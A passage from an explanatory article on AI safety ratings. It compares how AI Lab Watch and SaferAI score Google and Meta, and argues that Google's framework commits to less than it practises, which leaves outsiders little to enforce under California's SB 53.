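AI Lab Watch mostly measures other things. Its largest category, risk assessment, carries 27% of the weight and includes the tests a company runs on its models. Google scored 29% there and Meta 1%. On support for safety research, Google scored 56% and Meta 28%. These two categories account for about 70% of the gap between the companies. SaferAI gives no credit for either kind of work unless the framework promises it. The Future of Life Institute's results are consistent with this explanation, since its panel put Google only slightly ahead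 of Meta, with a C to a C-, in the part of its index that uses SaferAI's criteria.

By these measures, Google does considerably more safety work than Meta but has not committed to much more. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder and a co-author of the paper, similarly said in 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because it makes few solid commitments in its policies.

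### What a written promise is worth

Google argues in the framework that it needs flexibility because the underlying research is early and evolving, and it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need. That is a fair reason not to specify in 2026 how it will contain a 2028 model, but it is irrelevant to whether Google should name the body that approves a release or hire an auditor.

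Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework can understate or overstate what a company does. Google's framework understates its recent conduct. SaferAI marked Google down because it does not commit to publishing its test results, yet Google published a detailed safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. xAI's commitments overstated its conduct, since it had promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI's method also cannot measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could earn full marks for defining a danger threshold, even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it in time.

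The wording also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Courts have yet to settle what counts as a violation, but a company that writes "may" is harder to fine than one that writes "will". Google therefore has a reason to keep its promises loose even where its practice is good, and if that practice slipped, outsiders would have little to enforce under the law.
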